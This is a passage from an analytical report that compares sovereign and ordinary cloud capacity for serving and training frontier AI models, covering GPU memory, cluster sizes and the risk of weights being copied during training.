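S3NS comes closer, because two of its H100 servers could hold the weights, although the H100 is now an old chip for frontier work. In an ordinary region, a single B200 server can hold them, with 440 gigabytes left for conversations. A model that fits on one server also avoids the detour that confidential mode imposes on traffic between servers. The newest machines have far more memory. StorageNewsletter's *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) reports that AWS began renting out NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 systems in December 2025. Each links 72 GPUs in one rack, with roughly 20 terabytes of memory in total.

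AWS's separate cloud for the American government has had B200 servers since May 2026 (AWS, 2026), a little over nine months after they reached an ordinary region, so isolation itself does not explain the gap. The European cloud could presumably get them too if enough customers would pay. Serving a frontier model from a sovereign cloud therefore depends more on investment, and possibly export licences, than on engineering.

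Training is much further out of reach. AWS offers its B200 servers in clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, and in October 2025 it said that a system it had built for Anthropic contained nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. The European Sovereign Cloud does not support Capacity Blocks, the AWS product for reserving groups of AI servers in advance. Mistral's expansion, which the companies describe as a shared platform for training and inference, involves thousands of GPUs. Chip counts are a crude comparison, since one Vera Rubin GPU does the work of several older chips, but that difference is too small to make up for the gap in numbers.

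This limit affects even a developer that wants a sovereign cloud only for serving its model. Training takes place in large ordinary data centres. It produces the final weights there, along with months of checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can resume after a fault. An ordinary provider could therefore have copied the weights before they reached Brandenburg or Paris.
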